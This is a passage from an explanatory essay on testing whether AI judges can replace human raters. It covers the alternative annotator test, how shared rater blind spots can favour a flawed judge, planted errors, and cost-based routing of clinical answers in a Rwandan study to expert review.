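The test sets one rater aside and asks who is closer to the remaining raters on each item, the AI judge or the person left out. It counts the share of items on which the AI is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the AI. The AI wins against that rater if a statistical test supports this inequality:

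AI's share > person's share − ε

Here ε is a small allowance for the higher cost of human raters. The test repeats this for every rater, with a correction for multiple comparisons, and the AI passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models with four prompting methods on ten datasets. At least one combination passed on nine of the datasets, but that is a fairly low bar, since each dataset had up to 24 combinations. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to data in which different people judge different items. It replaces one human rating per item with the AI's and checks that agreement within the group doesn't fall by more than a small margin. Models passed in about half of its real-world set-ups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

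Both tests use raters' shared judgements as a stand-in for the truth. That is reasonable if most raters are usually right, but circular if they miss the same things.

In the earlier example of a shared blind spot, 20% of items had subtle flaws. The lay raters caught only 10% of those flaws but judged 95% of the other items correctly. Suppose a developer tests two AI judges against these raters. Both judges are always right on the items without subtle flaws, but the first misses every subtle flaw and the second catches them all.

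| | Agreement with a lay rater | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Another lay rater | 89% | 78% |
| AI judge that misses every subtle flaw | 94% | 80% |
| AI judge that is always right | 78% | 100% |

The judge with the blind spot agrees with people more than they agree with one another, so it looks like a good replacement. The perfect judge agrees with them less because it gives the right answer on items they get wrong. Unless ε is large, the alternative annotator test would therefore tend to reject the perfect judge and accept the one with the blind spot.

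Bavaresco and colleagues acknowledge that people and models may appear to agree because similar biases affect both. This worry is more than theoretical, because models' scores have been found to be closer to those of lay raters than to those of experts. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagreed most about the texts that divided people, which they attribute to ambiguity in the texts or instructions. But their comparison can't reveal texts on which the people and the models all made the same mistake.

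The same uncertainty can make an AI judge look worse than it is. Williams and colleagues point out that a model may disagree with clinicians because it is closer to the correct answer. Their study can't distinguish this from a model error, because medicine often has no complete, agreed standard.

Developers can avoid this circularity by testing AI judges on items where the answer doesn't depend on ordinary raters. Calderon and colleagues describe a version of their test that uses a single expert as the standard, so a pharmacist's judgments could replace those of lay raters for drug questions. Developers can also plant errors. If a pharmacist removes the kidney warning from a sound answer, the developer knows which version is worse and can measure how often people and AI judges notice.

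Planted errors may differ from the mistakes models make naturally. In the CriticGPT research, the inserted bugs were harder for people to find and more serious on average than the ones raters had found in ordinary training data. A person had already caught those natural bugs, so they were probably easier to find than natural bugs in general. A judge that does well on either the inserted bugs or the previously caught ones could still miss errors that nobody has thought to plant.

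### Deciding which answers need a person

Clinicians in the Rwandan study were paid $9.17 per answer, about 75 times the cost of the most expensive AI judge, which was 12 cents. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* estimates the cost of checking answers nationally. If each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day, clinician checks would cost more than $13 million a year, even at a tenth of that fee. The most expensive AI judge would cost a little under $2 million.

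AI judges are increasingly common in clinical evaluation, according to Li, Li and colleagues (2026) in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*. A developer could let them handle routine scoring and pass uncertain or high-stakes cases to experts. Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement between several models to find the uncertain cases. They measured disagreement on each text as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that gave a positive label, so it is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. On the tasks where people agreed most, it averaged 0.075 for texts that all three people labelled the same way and 0.25 for texts that divided them. Disagreement between models is therefore a useful guide to which cases people will find difficult.

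They don't help find errors that every model misses. In the Rwandan study, almost none of the possible cases of demographic bias would have reached a clinician, because the AI judges agreed that the answers were fine. A developer therefore also needs experts to check a random sample of the answers that the AI judges passed unanimously. If 2% of those answers had a hidden flaw, a sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one flawed answer, although the clinician would still have to notice the flaw. At the Rwandan fee, checking each of the 150 answers once would cost less than $1,400.
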